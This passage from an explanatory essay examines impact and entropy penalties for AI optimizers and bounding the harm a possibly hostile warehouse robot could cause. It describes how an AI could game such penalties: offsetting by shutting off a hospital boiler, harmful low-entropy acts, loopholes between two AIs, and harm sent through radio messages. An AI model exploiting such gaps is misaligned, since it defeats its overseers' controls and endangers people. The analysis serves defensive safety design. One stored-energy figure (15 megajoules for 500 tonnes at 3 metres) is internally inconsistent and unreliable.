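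Instead of a fixed limit, a designer could subtract points for the entropy an AI produces. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for filling a cauldron with water. Without a penalty, it might flood the workshop to make sure that the cauldron is full. The designer therefore makes its score

score = reward − λ × (entropy produced)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If this covers all the entropy produced in the universe, the AI has a strange incentive. Lifting 20 litres of water by one metre takes about 200 joules, which adds about 0.7 joules per kelvin of entropy once it has all turned into heat. The Sun's radiation carries off more than 6 × 10²² joules per kelvin every second. An AI that could put out the stars would gain far more by doing so than by anything it did with the cauldron.

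The designer could respond by penalizing the AI only for entropy above what would have been produced if it had done nothing, with no reward for producing less. The AI can then use offsets. If it switches off a hospital's one-megawatt boiler for an hour, it prevents the release of 3.6 gigajoules of heat and can release as much itself without penalty. To stop this, the designer would have to separate the effects the AI caused from those that would have happened anyway, which requires a model of what would have happened without it, and the AI would keep searching for gaps in each new rule.

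A more basic objection is that many plans could do serious harm while producing very little entropy. Swapping the labels on two drugs in a hospital pharmacy produces about as much entropy as swapping them back. Forging the owners' names in a land registry takes no more energy than correcting them. No value of λ would prevent this kind of harm without also preventing ordinary work.

Some researchers hope to penalise an AI for its impact in general, because "few side effects" might be easier to define than "no bad effects". An early version counts how many variables in the world an action affects. But every action affects everything at least slightly. A twitch of a thumb changes the gravitational pull on distant atoms, and a small change in the air can alter the weather months later. Every action therefore gets the same maximum penalty, which leaves their ranking unchanged. If carefully filling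 a container earns 0.99 points and flooding the workshop earns 1, the AI still floods the workshop.

This fault might not appear in testing. A weak AI with a crude model of the world would predict only a few effects of each action, so the penalty would seem to work. The penalty would stop working when the AI became capable enough to predict that its actions would affect everything.

Penalties measured against doing nothing can also fail when there are two AIs. If each would do the whole job in the other's absence, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference, so neither is penalized. Battery meters avoid this problem because they record the energy each machine uses, regardless of what the other would have done.

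### A warehouse robot with a network connection

A warehouse robot shows which of these ideas a designer could use. Suppose it weighs 40 kilograms, carries up to 20 more, and has a 3.6-megajoule (one kilowatt-hour) battery. Its charging dock supplies at most 500 watts, and a radio links it to the computer that runs the warehouse. The verifier knows nothing about the software and assumes it may be hostile.

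| Claim | What the verifier needs to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between charges, the battery delivers at most 3.6 MJ | The battery's capacity, and that the dock is the only inlet | Provable from energy alone |
| In a day, it delivers at most 47 MJ | The dock's 500-watt limit as well | Provable from energy alone |
| If the robot burns, it releases at most 2 GJ | Its mass and what it contains | Provable from energy, given barriers to nuclear reactions |
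| A blow to the chest stays below the pain limit | Limits on speed, pushing force and sharp edges | Needs contact limits |
| One collision cannot bring down a rack | A speed limit and tests of the rack | Needs contact limits |
| No message causes harm | How every receiver will respond | Not provable from any physical budget |

The figure for fire is based on 50 megajoules for each of the robot's 40 kilograms, slightly more than a kilogram of petrol releases when burned. That is enough to cover the robot's plastics, lithium and aluminium, but the figure leaves out the goods in the warehouse, which may also burn. The goods could also release energy by falling. If the warehouse holds 500 tonnes of them at an average height of 3 metres, that energy is about 15 megajoules, four times what the battery holds.

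Limiting energy alone gives almost no protection against collisions. If the battery's whole charge went into motion, the loaded robot would travel at about 346 metres a second, roughly the speed of sound. Limiting power is not enough either. A fuse that holds the battery to 1,900 watts still lets through 950 joules in half a second. That is nearly 600 times the 1.6 joules that the usual standard allows for a brief blow to the chest.

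The verifier therefore needs a limit on speed. The 60-kilogram robot has 1.6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.23 metres a second. But the motors may keep pushing during the collision. By the standard's figures, the chest can compress by about 11 millimetres before the force becomes too high, and a push of 70 newtons over that distance adds 0.8 joules. This leaves 0.8 joules for the robot's motion and lowers the safe speed to 0.16 metres a second. The proof also assumes the robot has no sharp edges. Protecting the face would require a much lower speed.

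At 0.16 metres a second, the robot takes about five minutes to travel down a 50-metre aisle. Most owners would rather fence off the aisles and let it travel at 2 metres a second, although people's safety would then depend on the fence. At that speed, the robot carries 120 joules of kinetic energy. If tests show that the rack's posts withstand a blow of 400 joules, the verifier can prove that a single collision will not bring the rack down. Repeated blows might weaken a post, so the robot should have a bump sensor that cuts the power after the first collision.

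The robot's radio is much harder to deal with. If a short message takes a tenth of a millijoule, the battery could power 36 billion of them. If the robot can give orders to 200 others of the same type, the verifier has to count all 720 megajoules in their batteries. A false report that a shelf is empty might make the warehouse computer order goods nobody needs, and a message to the fire doors might lock people in.

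The designer could add hardware that lets the robot send only 16 fixed messages. This guarantees a limit on the chance of harm from a single message. Each bit can at most double that chance, as with the thief and the safe, so a hostile robot with 16 choices (four bits) can make an accident at most 16 times as likely as a random message would. If random messages cause a serious accident one time in a million, the robot's chance is at most one in 62,500. The hardware would also have to send the message at a fixed time, since the timing could carry information. With five messages, however, there are more than a million possible sequences, so the same calculation no longer gives a useful limit.

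Limits on the equipment that receives the system's commands are more useful. The warehouse computer could be limited to ordering 20 pallets a day, and the other robots could have their own speed limits in hardware. The fire doors could open by hand regardless of any network command. The verifier can check each of these limits separately, but it has no proof that a worker won't walk into an aisle after reading on a screen that it is clear. The gate to the fenced aisles should therefore cut the robots' power and apply their brakes whenever it opens.
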